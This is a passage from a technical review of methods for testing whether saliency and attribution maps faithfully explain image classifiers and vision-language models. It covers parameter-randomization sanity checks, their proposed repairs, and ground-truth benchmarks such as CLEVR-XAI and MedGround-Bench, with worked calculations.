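Adebayo and colleagues report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that blocks negative gradients as they pass back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation as giving similar maps at every stage of the cascading test, even after global changes to the model. The textbook calls both methods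 that failed essentially edge detectors.

This matters because such maps can do well on other tests, as guided backpropagation did on MAS. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) measured how much the class score from VGG16, an image classifier, fell as the top 20% of pixels were removed. Guided backpropagation scored 2.302, close to the best result of 2.474 and well above integrated gradients (1.851) and a random map (1.585). Edges often lie on the object, so a map of edges can highlight pixels the classifier needs without depending on anything the classifier has learned.

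For some other methods, Adebayo and colleagues found that visual inspection and the ranking gave different results. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of gradient × input, where the outline of a bird stayed visible as the weights were randomized. The method multiplies each pixel by its gradient. If the gradients become random noise, the products are still large wherever the pixel values are large, so a viewer still sees the bird. But the signs of the products are now random, so a ranking that uses the signs has little in common with the original.

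Many tests ignore the sign of each region's score, which can decide the result. Suppose three regions score 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 before randomization and −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 after. Each region that supported the answer now counts against it, and vice versa, so the correlation between the signed scores is −1. The absolute values are unchanged, so their correlation is 1.

### Why a faithful map may hardly change

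Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argued that the cascading test can give a faithful map a bad score. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their reasons. While the top layers are random, the lower layers keep their trained weights and pass on the same features as before. Strong activations from these lower layers can still dominate the response. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also carry features past the random layers unchanged. The model's internal response to the image may therefore change less than expected, and a correct map of the partly randomized model would still resemble the original.

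A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a unit in a random layer receives an activation of 10 from the cup and 1 from the wall, and multiplies each by a random weight from the same normal distribution. The cup's contribution is the larger of the two in absolute size whenever the ratio of the wall's weight to the cup's is less than 10 in absolute value, which has a probability of

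$$\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan(10) \approx 0.94$$

A map that still puts the cup first would be right about this random unit 94% of the time.

Hedström and colleagues suggest randomizing layers from the input upwards, or comparing the trained model only with a fully random one. Both options remove the trained lower layers but keep the skip connections. A fully random network also still responds to the image, and a patch full of detail will generally affect its output more than a plain one.

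The choice of images has a similar effect. If a photograph shows one object on a plain background, a map of almost any model is likely to mark that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore tests models on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the relevant object for the trained model and gave clearly different maps for a random one. This version of the check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients, which puts the best-known result of the original study in doubt. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation may produce similar maps for trained and random models partly because the images contain little besides the main object.

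### Why noisy maps pass too easily

Binder and colleagues also objected to the similarity measures, whose scores are lowest for unrelated random patterns. A method with noisy maps can pass the test because its noise is different each time.

Suppose a method ignores the weights completely and always returns the same outline of the image, plus fresh noise with three times the variance of the outline. The expected correlation between its maps before and after randomization is about

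$$\frac{1}{1 + 3} = 0.25$$

The meaningful part of the map has not changed, but the result still looks like a pass. A purely random map does even better, with an average correlation of zero.

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs to the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). The first, sMPRT, adds small random disturbances to the image, makes a map for each of *N* disturbed copies, and compares the averages:

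$$q_{\text{sMPRT}} = \rho\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i, \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i \right)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the trained model's map for copy *i*, *êᵢ* is the randomized model's map, and ρ is any similarity measure. They recommend *N* = 50. If the noise in the example is independent between copies, averaging divides its variance by 50, and the correlation rises from 0.25 to 1/(1 + 3/50) = 0.94, so the method now clearly fails the test.

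On two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected, and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging 50 maps also doesn't help a user who gets a single noisy one, and Hedström and colleagues concede that noise is arguably a property of a method, in which case removing it before the test is unfair.

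The second repair, eMPRT, drops the pairwise comparison. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole model is random:

$$q_{\text{eMPRT}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

To calculate ξ, the tester sorts the map's scores into *B* bins, and *p_b* is the share of scores in bin *b*. The idea is that a random model gives less certain predictions, so its maps should be less orderly. A higher ξ is better, and a random map scores about zero because it is equally disorderly with trained and random weights.

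This measure ignores where the scores are, so it can complement a rank correlation but can't replace it. In the kitchen example, sorting each map's scores into four equal bins between its lowest and highest value gives an entropy of 0.87 for the original map, 1.01 for method 1 and 1.33 for method 2. The eMPRT scores are then 0.17 for method 1 and 0.53 for method 2. Method 2 gets the better score because its values are more evenly spread, even though it kept almost exactly the same ranking. Six regions are far too few for a real histogram, but the problem doesn't depend on the number of regions. If randomization moved every score to a different place without changing the set of values, eMPRT would be zero.

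Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random control on four combinations of classifier and dataset, and eMPRT reordered them considerably. It ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which is the opposite of the original finding. No method was best in every setting. The random control usually ranked low, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly lower. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass the check if the only question is whether the map depends on the weights.

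They also scored the reliability of each version of the check from 0 to 1. A reliable check gives stable scores under slight disturbances and clearly different scores under severe ones. eMPRT or sMPRT beat the original check in each of 16 comparisons, but the margins on the ImageNet classifiers were at most 0.051 and mostly smaller than the variation between runs. The highest score was 0.740, for eMPRT on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. None of the three versions is reliable enough to settle a close ranking.

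### Recent results

Four recent papers apply the check to new attribution methods, three of them on vision transformers or similar networks. The papers randomize different parts of the model and use different measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) presents HiT, an image classifier that keeps the contributions of different patches separate and adds them up only at the end. Its map therefore comes from the prediction itself, and the patch scores add up to the class score. The paper reports that under cascading randomization, both the rank correlation and the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, fell below 0.5 and then stayed level as more layers were randomized.

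They take the low correlations as a sign that the map shows what the model sees. It may be more informative that the correlation levelled off above zero as more layers were made random, since HiT's map is close to correct by construction. Binder and colleagues' argument predicts this result, and it suggests that a remaining correlation of a few tenths is weak evidence against a map.

Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*, present DAAM, which adds up a classifier's attention maps block by block. On DeiT-small, a transformer with 12 blocks, they randomized the linear layers of the attention modules from the top down. The example maps visibly degrade, but the paper gives no similarity scores. The test also leaves out the feed-forward layers, so some trained weights remain even after the last step.

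The most informative numbers come from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask whose visible pixels preserve a chosen output of the model. Because the masks can look like the output of an edge detector, they randomized every parameter at once and ran the search again on 100 ImageNet images. Elsewhere in the paper they compare masks from different random starts and from two different networks, which gives the result a scale. IoU is the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

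| Masks compared | Pearson correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model, different random starts | 0.83–0.87 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Two trained models, different architectures | 0.27–0.33 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Trained model and fully random model | 0.278 | 0.042 |

The first row rules out the objection about noise, because repeated searches on one model give similar masks. SEAMS clearly depends on the weights. But by Pearson correlation, the random model's mask is about as similar to the trained model's as another trained model's mask would be, so the correlation alone can't distinguish a model that has learned nothing from one that has learned to use different evidence. The IoU does distinguish them, though how close 0.042 is to chance depends on the size of the masks. Two random masks have an IoU of about 0.04 if each covers 8% of the image, and about 0.01 if each covers 2%.

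SplitLRP, one of several methods in *Hidden Monotonicity*, fails the randomization test. It rewrites a classifier as the difference between two networks with no negative weights, then applies layer-wise relevance propagation. When Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, the maps before and after had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 and an HOG similarity of about 0.99. Only SSIM was much lower, at 0.45–0.56.

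A deletion curve depends only on the order of the regions, so the maps from the damaged and intact classifiers would get almost the same deletion score. One version of SplitLRP scored 2.290 in the pixel-removal test described earlier, about the same as guided backpropagation, so someone relying on that test alone would have recommended it.

Zimmermann and Loho trace the failure to the non-negative weights, which can erase information about where the relevance started. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two regions and each layer turns the relevance (*a*, *b*) into (3*a* + *b*, *a* + *b*). If all the relevance starts on the first region, three layers turn (1, 0) into (34, 14), which gives the first region 71% of the total. If it all starts on the second, they turn (0, 1) into (14, 6), which gives the first region 70%. The map at the bottom of the network is therefore nearly the same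 wherever the relevance starts at the top. SplitCAM and SplitGrad, which use the same rewritten network but correct the backward pass, changed more than any of the paper's baselines.

An explanation map can also be sensitive to the weights without being accurate about location. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 classifiers on three datasets with five explanation methods. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently make them agree better with the annotated regions.

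### Running the check on an assistant

No published study appears to apply this check systematically to assistants such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, or to methods that explain CLIP, the image-and-text model that supplies LLaVA's vision encoder. Which methods would pass on an assistant is therefore an open question. The protocol below is a proposal that adapts the classifier tests and their repairs.

1. Choose questions whose answers depend on the image, by comparing the target scores on the intact and emptied images. If the answer comes from a language prior, the original map may be mostly noise, and noise changes after any intervention.
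2. Record the trained model's answer and explain exactly those tokens for every version of the model. A randomized model would generate a different answer, so a new map could change simply because it explains different words.
3. Make the original map twice, with different random seeds if the method uses any. The similarity between the two is the highest value that later comparisons can be expected to reach.
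4. Randomize the output layer, the decoder blocks, the projector and the vision encoder separately, restoring the trained weights each time. Then randomize all of them together. Use at least three random draws for each, and keep the spread of the weights in each layer the same, for example by shuffling them.
5. Compare the maps by signed and unsigned rank correlation and by the overlap of their top 10% of patches. For noisy methods, average over slightly disturbed images first, as in sMPRT.
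6. Compare both maps with control maps, including an edge detector.
7. Make a causal map for every version of the model.

Two implementation details can spoil step 4. Some models use the same matrix to embed input words and score output words, so randomizing the output layer would also scramble the question. In Qwen3-VL, the tester has to randomize both the main projector and the small networks that supply the extra visual tokens.

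The control maps show how much of the remaining similarity comes from the image itself. If *r* is the correlation between the maps before and after, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with the edge map, the correlation that remains after allowing for edges is

$$r' = \frac{r - r_1 r_2}{\sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}}$$

With *r* = 0.5 and *r*₁ = *r*₂ = 0.7, this gives 0.01/0.51 = 0.02, so edges account for nearly all the similarity between these two maps.

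Step 7 answers Binder and colleagues' main objection, that nobody knows in advance how much a faithful map should change when, say, the decoder is randomized. The causal map gives an estimate. If the causal maps from before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.4, a similar correlation between the attribution maps is no evidence against them. If the causal correlation drops to 0.1 and the attribution correlation stays at 0.8, the attribution maps don't reflect the change in the model. Computing a causal map on an 8 × 8 grid takes 65 passes for each version of the model. The trained model and three draws of each of five kinds of damage make 16 versions, or 1,040 passes per image.

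A random output layer can make these causal maps misleading. LLaVA-1.5 chooses from about 32,000 tokens, and after randomization each may have a probability near 1/32,000 whichever part of the image is hidden. Hiding a region then changes the probabilities very little, but a rank correlation uses only the order of the changes and ignores their size. The tester should therefore record both.

If a map survives, the likely meaning depends on which part was random:

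| Randomized part | What it would mean if the map stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Output layer | The map does not depend on which word it is supposed to explain |
| Decoder blocks | The map reflects the visual tokens as they enter the decoder, not how the decoder uses them |
| Projector | The map follows the strength of the visual features, regardless of whether the decoder can interpret them |
| Vision encoder | The map follows edges, brightness or position |
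| Everything | The map does not depend on anything the model has learned |

These readings assume that the causal map changed. If it did not, the model's own dependence on the regions may have stayed the same.

Randomizing the output layer cannot change raw attention or attention rollout maps if the answer tokens are fixed and the output matrix is separate, because the decoder computes the attention weights before it applies the output layer. The correlation between the original and new maps will be exactly 1. A model with the same attention weights but a different output layer could prefer "No" to "Yes" and still have the same map. Attention can contain useful information about where the decoder took content from, but it can't show why the decoder preferred one word to another. Gradient-weighted attention depends on the output layer, so it could pass this test.

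### Changing the question or the target word

A related check keeps the trained weights and changes the question. If the kitchen photograph contains a cup and a clock, the map for "Is there a cup?" should differ from the map for "Is there a clock?" This check takes less compute than randomization, and the model works normally throughout.

Liao and colleagues did something similar with six images that DeiT-small had misclassified. The classifier labelled one of them "Greater Swiss Mountain Dog", and the map for that label marked the dog. The map for the correct label, "hatchet", marked the hatchet. The other five maps also moved to the correct object when the correct label was used. These six selected examples show that the map can change with the target label, but not how often it does.

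For a vision-language assistant, changing only the target word is a stricter test than changing the question. Changing the question alters the model's input, so almost any method's explanation will change somehow. When only the target word changes, the image, the question and the internal state before the answer all stay the same. A raw attention map from the last token of the prompt always fails this stricter test, because it is the same for every possible next word.

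"Yes" and "No" are a poor choice of target words. If they are the only possible answers and *p* is the probability of "Yes", then

$$\nabla \log (1 - p) = -\frac{p}{1 - p} \, \nabla \log p$$

With *p* = 0.9, every gradient for "No" is −9 times the gradient for "Yes". This exactly reverses the signed map and leaves the ranking in a map of absolute values unchanged, so neither map moves to different evidence. An open question such as "What is on the table?", with "cup" and "clock" as alternative targets, avoids this problem.

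The tester also needs to know how much the map should change between questions. Suppose 40% of a map's total falls on the cup for the cup question and 35% for the clock question. That 5-point difference means little if rewording the cup question as "Does the picture show a cup?" already shifts the share by 4 points. Some changes of question should leave the map the same, because questions such as "Is there a cup?" and "What colour is the cup?" may well depend on the same region. Attention sinks can also keep a map from changing when the evidence has changed.

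A map that highlights whichever object the question names can still be unfaithful. An object detector that located the named object would produce such a map, even if the model answered from learned associations rather than the image. Detecting this problem requires images for which the model's answer is known to depend on a particular region.

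## Test images whose decisive evidence is known

A tester can know where the evidence is by generating the whole scene, composing an image from tiles or pasted objects, or editing a real image and keeping the edited version only if the model's answer changes. For the question "Is there a cup on the table?", the tester could render a kitchen with one cup at known coordinates, paste a cup into a photograph, or remove the cup from a photograph and check that the model's answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

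Knowing where the cup is does not show that the model used it, because the model may say "Yes" from habit. Each design therefore leaves something to prove:

| Design | What the tester knows | What the tester still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | Where every object is and which ones the question concerns | That the model did not guess or use another cue |
| Composed image | Where the inserted tile or object is | That the output depends on it, and that the odd-looking image has not changed how the model works |
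| Edited real image | That a change in this region changed the answer | That the missing evidence caused the change, not traces of the editing |

### Generated scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) set the precedent for questions about images. CLEVR is a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, and a small program generates each question. CLEVR-XAI adds 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each. Its 39,761 simple questions are each about one object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", so the correct region is that object's outline.

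Its 100,000 complex questions may involve several objects, so there is no single right way to choose the region. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the narrowest mask contains only the cube, which the question must identify uniquely. A wider mask adds the objects to the cube's left. The widest mask covers every object in the scene and allows a weaker check of whether the explanation avoids the grey background, which never contains the answer.

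Arras and colleagues score maps in two ways. If *R*ₖ is the map's score for pixel *k* and *G* is the set of pixels in the correct region, then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} R_k}{\sum_{k} R_k}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\,\text{top } |G| \text{ pixels} \cap G\,|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the correct region consists of two of six equal parts. A map that gives those two parts 0.50 and 0.20 out of a total of 1 has a mass accuracy of 0.70. A nearly flat map, with 0.18 on each of the two and 0.16 on each of the others, has a mass accuracy of 0.36. Both maps have a rank accuracy of 1. Neither score requires the map to fill an object's outline exactly, which is sensible because the model may need only part of the object.

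This test doesn't alter the image or the model, so it avoids the unfamiliar-input problem of deletion curves. However, the published scores are optimistic, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported each method's best result on the benchmark itself.

The tests used a Relation Network trained on CLEVR, not an assistant. With an assistant, a correct answer to a simple question would be weak evidence that it used the object the question asks about. CLEVR has only two materials and eight colours, so a guess is right half the time for material and one time in eight for colour. A tester could render the scene again with the object in the other material and keep the question only if the assistant's answer changes too. Rendering the scene again would leave no traces of editing.

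Even then, the outline of the target may be too narrow. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a model has to rule out the large cyan sphere and the tiny cyan cube, so a faithful map might give some weight to both.

### A shape on a crowded background

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, compose images by placing a shape on a page from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape is a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, which gives six classes. Its colour, size, rotation and position are random. All classes use the same backgrounds, so the background doesn't predict the class. The four image classifiers they trained reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, compared with one in six for guessing.

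This is much better evidence that a classifier uses the shape than the shape's presence in the image. But it applies to the whole shape, and a classifier might recognize a triangle from one corner. To tell an empty square from a filled one, a classifier also has to use the area inside the outline, where the empty square shows only background. Scoring an explanation against a mask of only the drawn pixels would treat highlighting that area as an error.

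Domeniconi and colleagues use the images mainly to test metrics. One metric, Average Drop, is how much confidence the classifier loses when the image is multiplied by the map. Another, ADCC, combines Average Drop with the map's complexity, which is its average value, and its coherency, which is its correlation with a new map made from the multiplied image.

A trivial map can fool both metrics. It has the value 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which keep it unchanged when software rescales maps to that range. Multiplying by this map only dims the picture. If the classifier loses 10% of its confidence, an invented figure, and the map comes out the same the second time, then

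$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} + \frac{1}{1 - 0.1}} = 0.73$$

Their replacement, ARCC, uses ROAD instead of Average Drop. ROAD here is the classifier's confidence after the lowest-ranked pixels are removed, minus its confidence after the highest-ranked pixels are removed. The trivial map gives the pixels almost no ranking, so this difference is close to zero. With a ROAD score of 0.01, ARCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 100) = 0.03.

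On the shape images, ARCC agreed best with the known regions. Some of its lead over ROAD may come from the use of cosine similarity to measure agreement, because cosine similarity and ARCC both depend on the sizes of a map's scores, while ROAD uses only their order. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset whose reference score involves removing parts of a bird, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

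### One tile in a grid

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, test the similarity maps of ColPali, a model that retrieves document pages matching a query. ColPali turns each page into a 32 × 32 grid of patch vectors *d*ⱼ and each word or word fragment of the query into a vector *q*ᵢ. The page's score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \max_j \, \langle q_i, d_j \rangle$$

so each part of the query contributes its similarity to the best-matching patch. The map for a word shows its similarity to every patch.

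Each test page is a grid of tiles aligned with the model's patches, and one tile differs from the rest. On the simplest pages, this tile is black and the rest are white. On the others, it contains a word, and the remaining tiles are blank, repeat a different word or contain filler text. Zimmermann and Boussard placed the differing tile in every position and recorded whether it had the highest similarity.

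On the black-and-white grids, ColPali never ranked the special tile first, wherever the tile was. It often ranked the tile highly, but not when the tile was in an O-shaped area near the bottom left or along the edges of the page. ColQwen, a related retriever, had a different positional bias. Its accuracy on the same kind of grid ranged from 0 to 100% depending on where the tile was.

These misses are consistent with the map correctly showing how ColPali computed its score, because the top patch vector does determine the word's contribution. But that vector may contain information from elsewhere on the page. *ColPali* (2024), which introduced the model, shows maps in which a few white patches have high similarity, and suggests that the model uses these patches to store information about the whole image. Zimmermann and Boussard did not remove the black tile and recompute the score, which would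 show whether the score depended on it.

The black-and-white grids also look nothing like ordinary documents, and accuracy rose as the pages became more realistic, so the complete failure on the grids is a poor guide to error rates on real pages. But localization errors matter even when the map is faithful to the score. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025), for example, uses the patch similarities to retrieve regions within a page, and a positional bias could make such a system retrieve the wrong paragraph.

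Gemma-3-4B, the only assistant in the study, located the special tile best of the three models when the other tiles were blank, but the two retrievers did better on pages full of text. When the other tiles repeated a word related to the target instead of an unrelated one, the special tile's rank worsened for both retrievers and improved for Gemma. Gemma does not choose its answers by comparing text and patch vectors in this way, so even a perfect similarity map would not show that it had used the tile.

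### MedGround-Bench

Xiong and colleagues did check that an assistant's answer depended on the region. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, starts from 6,170 questions about three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around findings. A question has to pass three steps for each model:

1. The model answers "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" correctly. The experts marked every finding in question, so the correct answer is always "yes".
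2. RadEdit, a generative editor for X-rays, repaints the area inside the boxes to remove the finding. The model has to change its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes, once with the prompt "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality". The model has to keep its original answer both times.

A model that says "yes" to everything passes the first step but fails the second. Gemma3-4B, for example, answered 84.7% of the questions on the ImaGenome collection correctly, but only 3.0% of them passed all the steps.

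Xiong and colleagues ran the filter on six open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and MedGemma. The filter left 3,940 samples, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. A sample is one model's answer to one question, so the same X-ray can appear several times.

They then tested 11 existing attribution methods and their own, MedFocus. To compare maps with the experts' boxes, they converted each map into boxes as well. If *A* is the area marked by the map and *B* the area marked by the experts, the scores are

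$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

These are the results for direct answers, in per cent. VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR are the other two collections.

| Method | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | ImaGenome IoU | VinDR-CXR IoU | PadChest-GR IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head | 48.2 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
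| Attention rollout | 12.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| LRP | 22.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.3 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 80.6 | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.4 | 65.4 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.4 | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Asking the model for a box | 15.2 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Asking for a region, then segmenting it | 46.6 | 74.6 | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
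| Occlusion | 60.3 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 50.4 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| MedFocus | 64.7 | 80.1 | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the existing methods reliably finds the evidence. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because IoU is high for some maps that contain no information and low for some that do.

### What marking the whole X-ray earns

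As noted earlier, a box around nearly the whole X-ray would match gradient-weighted attention's leading score on ImaGenome. The method's IoU (39.24%) and precision (39.25%) are nearly equal because the area it highlights contains almost all of the area the experts marked. When the highlighted area contains all of the experts' area, the union of the two is just the highlighted area, so both scores equal the experts' area divided by the highlighted area. If the highlighted area is the whole image, both scores equal the share of the image that the experts marked.

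The same happens on the other collections, where recall is 100% and IoU equals precision, at 7.73% and 22.73%. An area that includes every box, regardless of the box's position, is almost certainly the whole X-ray.

An image of 100 cells with evidence in 39 of them shows how IoU can favour a map that marks everything:

| Marked area | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cells | 39% | 100% | 39% |
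| 10 cells, all on the evidence | 100% | 26% | 26% |
| 39 cells, 30 of them on the evidence | 77% | 77% | 63% |

The map in the second row highlights nothing outside the decisive evidence, yet its IoU is lower than that of the map in the first row. Occlusion shows a milder form of this mismatch between precision and IoU on the real data. Its precision on ImaGenome is 60.25%, well above the roughly 39% expected from a random spot, but its IoU is only 22.16% because its recall is 36.72%. Occlusion has the highest precision of the existing methods on all three collections. It is also more precise than MedFocus on VinDR-CXR (22.1% against 16.0%) and PadChest-GR (44.0% against 41.1%).

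On every collection, attention rollout and LRP are less precise than a random spot. This may be because they tend to highlight the margins of the image, or because some of their maps produce no usable box and score zero.

### The threshold problem

Converting maps to boxes affects the scores considerably. The software keeps the pixels above the 90th percentile of a map's non-zero values, groups neighbouring pixels, discards groups of fewer than 16 pixels and draws a tight box around each remaining group, up to ten per image. A map that marks a tenth of the pixels can still produce a box around the whole image. For example, on an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels, a frame six pixels thick along the edge covers about a tenth of the area, but the tight box around it covers the entire image.

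The choice of layer may also have contributed. For the attention-based methods, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and gradient-weighted attention, Xiong and colleagues chose the layer or head with the highest average IoU on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions. If most layers produce small, imprecise boxes, this rule favors a layer whose map produces one very large box.

To check whether the fixed threshold was unfair to the existing methods, they tuned it for three of them on the same 144 questions. The results cover all three collections, and the arrows run from the fixed to the tuned threshold:

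| Method | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head | 35.3 → 30.8 | 22.6 → 70.2 | 14.0 → 25.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.1 → 34.5 | 21.6 → 75.5 | 13.2 → 26.4 |
| Occlusion | 44.9 → 37.6 | 41.4 → 67.1 | 20.4 → 25.8 |
| MedFocus (no threshold) | 45.4 | 77.7 | 37.9 |

Integrated gradients had the lowest IoU of the three existing methods before tuning and the highest after. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 7 points to 1, so most of the original difference between the methods came from the threshold.

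Xiong and colleagues emphasize that the tuned methods remain far behind MedFocus. The tuned methods are also no better than marking everything. Gradient-weighted attention's average IoU, weighted by the number of samples in each collection, is 26.3%, almost the same as the tuned methods' scores. Tuning for IoU rewards larger boxes, so it can raise a method's score while making its map less specific.

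Mass accuracy would avoid the threshold. A flat map over the whole image would score about 39% on ImaGenome, and a map with all its weight on a small part of the evidence would score 100%. If a paper reports only IoU, readers need at least the scores of a whole-image box and a central box for comparison.

### Why MedFocus does well

MedFocus hides one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart. It has 11 regions and four combinations, such as both lungs together. To locate them, it matches the X-ray to a normal one with known anatomy and refines the outlines with MedSAM, a medical segmentation model. It then blacks out the box around each region or combination *c* and adds up the losses in log-probability over the tokens of the original answer:

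$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\bigl(0, \; \log p(y_t \mid \text{original}) - \log p(y_t \mid c \text{ hidden})\bigr)$$

MedFocus attributes the answer to the candidate region with the largest Δ. If exp(−Δ) is 0.75 or higher for every candidate, it marks the whole image instead, on the assumption that no single region drove the answer.

This output suits the benchmark because MedFocus draws boxes around anatomical regions, and its list of regions comes from ImaGenome, the collection on which it does best. At least one lung falls within the annotation in 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples, and MedFocus chose each lung in about three quarters of them. The comparison lacks a control that always marks both lungs, which would show how much of MedFocus's score depends on the model. MedFocus also earns partial credit when it marks the whole image because no region stands out.

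The choice of regions matters. When Xiong and colleagues kept the hiding step but changed the method of finding regions, overall IoU ranged from 7.0% to 37.9%. On VinDR-CXR, where the experts' boxes are smallest and a whole lung matches them poorly, MedFocus beat occlusion by only 1.2 points.

Region size may also explain why occlusion did worse. Xiong and colleagues describe its patches as 8 × 8 pixels, but its running time is about the same as for RISE's 64 masks, which fits an 8 × 8 grid of larger patches better. On such a grid, a finding that covers 39% of the image spans about 25 patches, so hiding one patch leaves most of the evidence in place, whereas MedFocus can hide all of it at once.

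They also tested whether blacking out the chosen region did more than damage the picture. The original answer's probability averaged 0.22 with the chosen region hidden and 0.57 with a same-sized box hidden elsewhere. Some difference was inevitable, though, because MedFocus had chosen the region that lowered the probability most when hidden. A better sign is that MedFocus did not benefit from using the benchmark's own editor, RadEdit. Its IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3% when it repainted regions with RadEdit instead of blacking them out.

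With step-by-step answers, MedFocus still had an IoU of 53.0% on ImaGenome, while Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5% to 23.7%. These scores are harder to interpret because the filter checked only that the final yes or no depended on the boxed region, while the maps explain the probability of the entire written reasoning. A faithful map may well mark other parts of the X-ray that the model described in its reasoning.

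### How much the filter proves

Only 2.3% of the direct questions remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on it and tested separately. The two MedGemma models accounted for 505 of the 804 direct ImaGenome samples. Recomputing the averages from each model's results shows that every sample counts equally, so the main ImaGenome scores mostly describe MedGemma.

Filtering also changes the mix of questions. On ImaGenome, it raised the share of questions about findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions from 27.8% to 44.7%. Repainting a large area probably removes more of the evidence, or disturbs the model more, so the answer changes more often. With more of these large findings, the boxes cover a larger share of the image, which raises the score for marking everything.

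The boxes are also coarse. The model might use only the edge of a cloudy area in the lung, and a faithful map would then have low recall. Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that a retained region is necessary for the answer but may not be the only evidence. Low precision is therefore stronger evidence against a map than low recall.

Traces of the editing are a smaller concern than they might seem. RadEdit could leave an unnatural texture that makes the model answer "no", but the model's answer must also stay the same after two edits outside the boxes, and these often cover a larger area. RadEdit might also remove something other than the finding, such as a tube that often accompanies it. The changed answer would still show that the decisive evidence was inside the box, which is enough to test a region map.

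Random changes of answer are harder to rule out. Suppose any repainting makes the model change its answer with probability *p*, regardless of where the edit is, and the three edits act independently. The share of correct answers that pass the other two steps is then

$$p(1 - p)^2$$

With *p* = 0.1, this is 8.1%, and can never exceed 14.8%. Among its correct direct answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 9.3%. Of the 18 combinations of model and collection, only the two MedGemma models on ImaGenome clearly passed more than 14.8%, with 34% and 24%.

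The other samples are not necessarily noise, and real edits are unlikely to be independent. Occlusion's precision suggests that many boxes contain evidence that matters to the models. But the low pass rates alone don't show whether the answers depend on that evidence or are merely unstable. Xiong and colleagues could estimate the noise by counting how often an answer stays the same after the edit inside the boxes but changes after one outside them.

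## Why plausible maps fail causal tests

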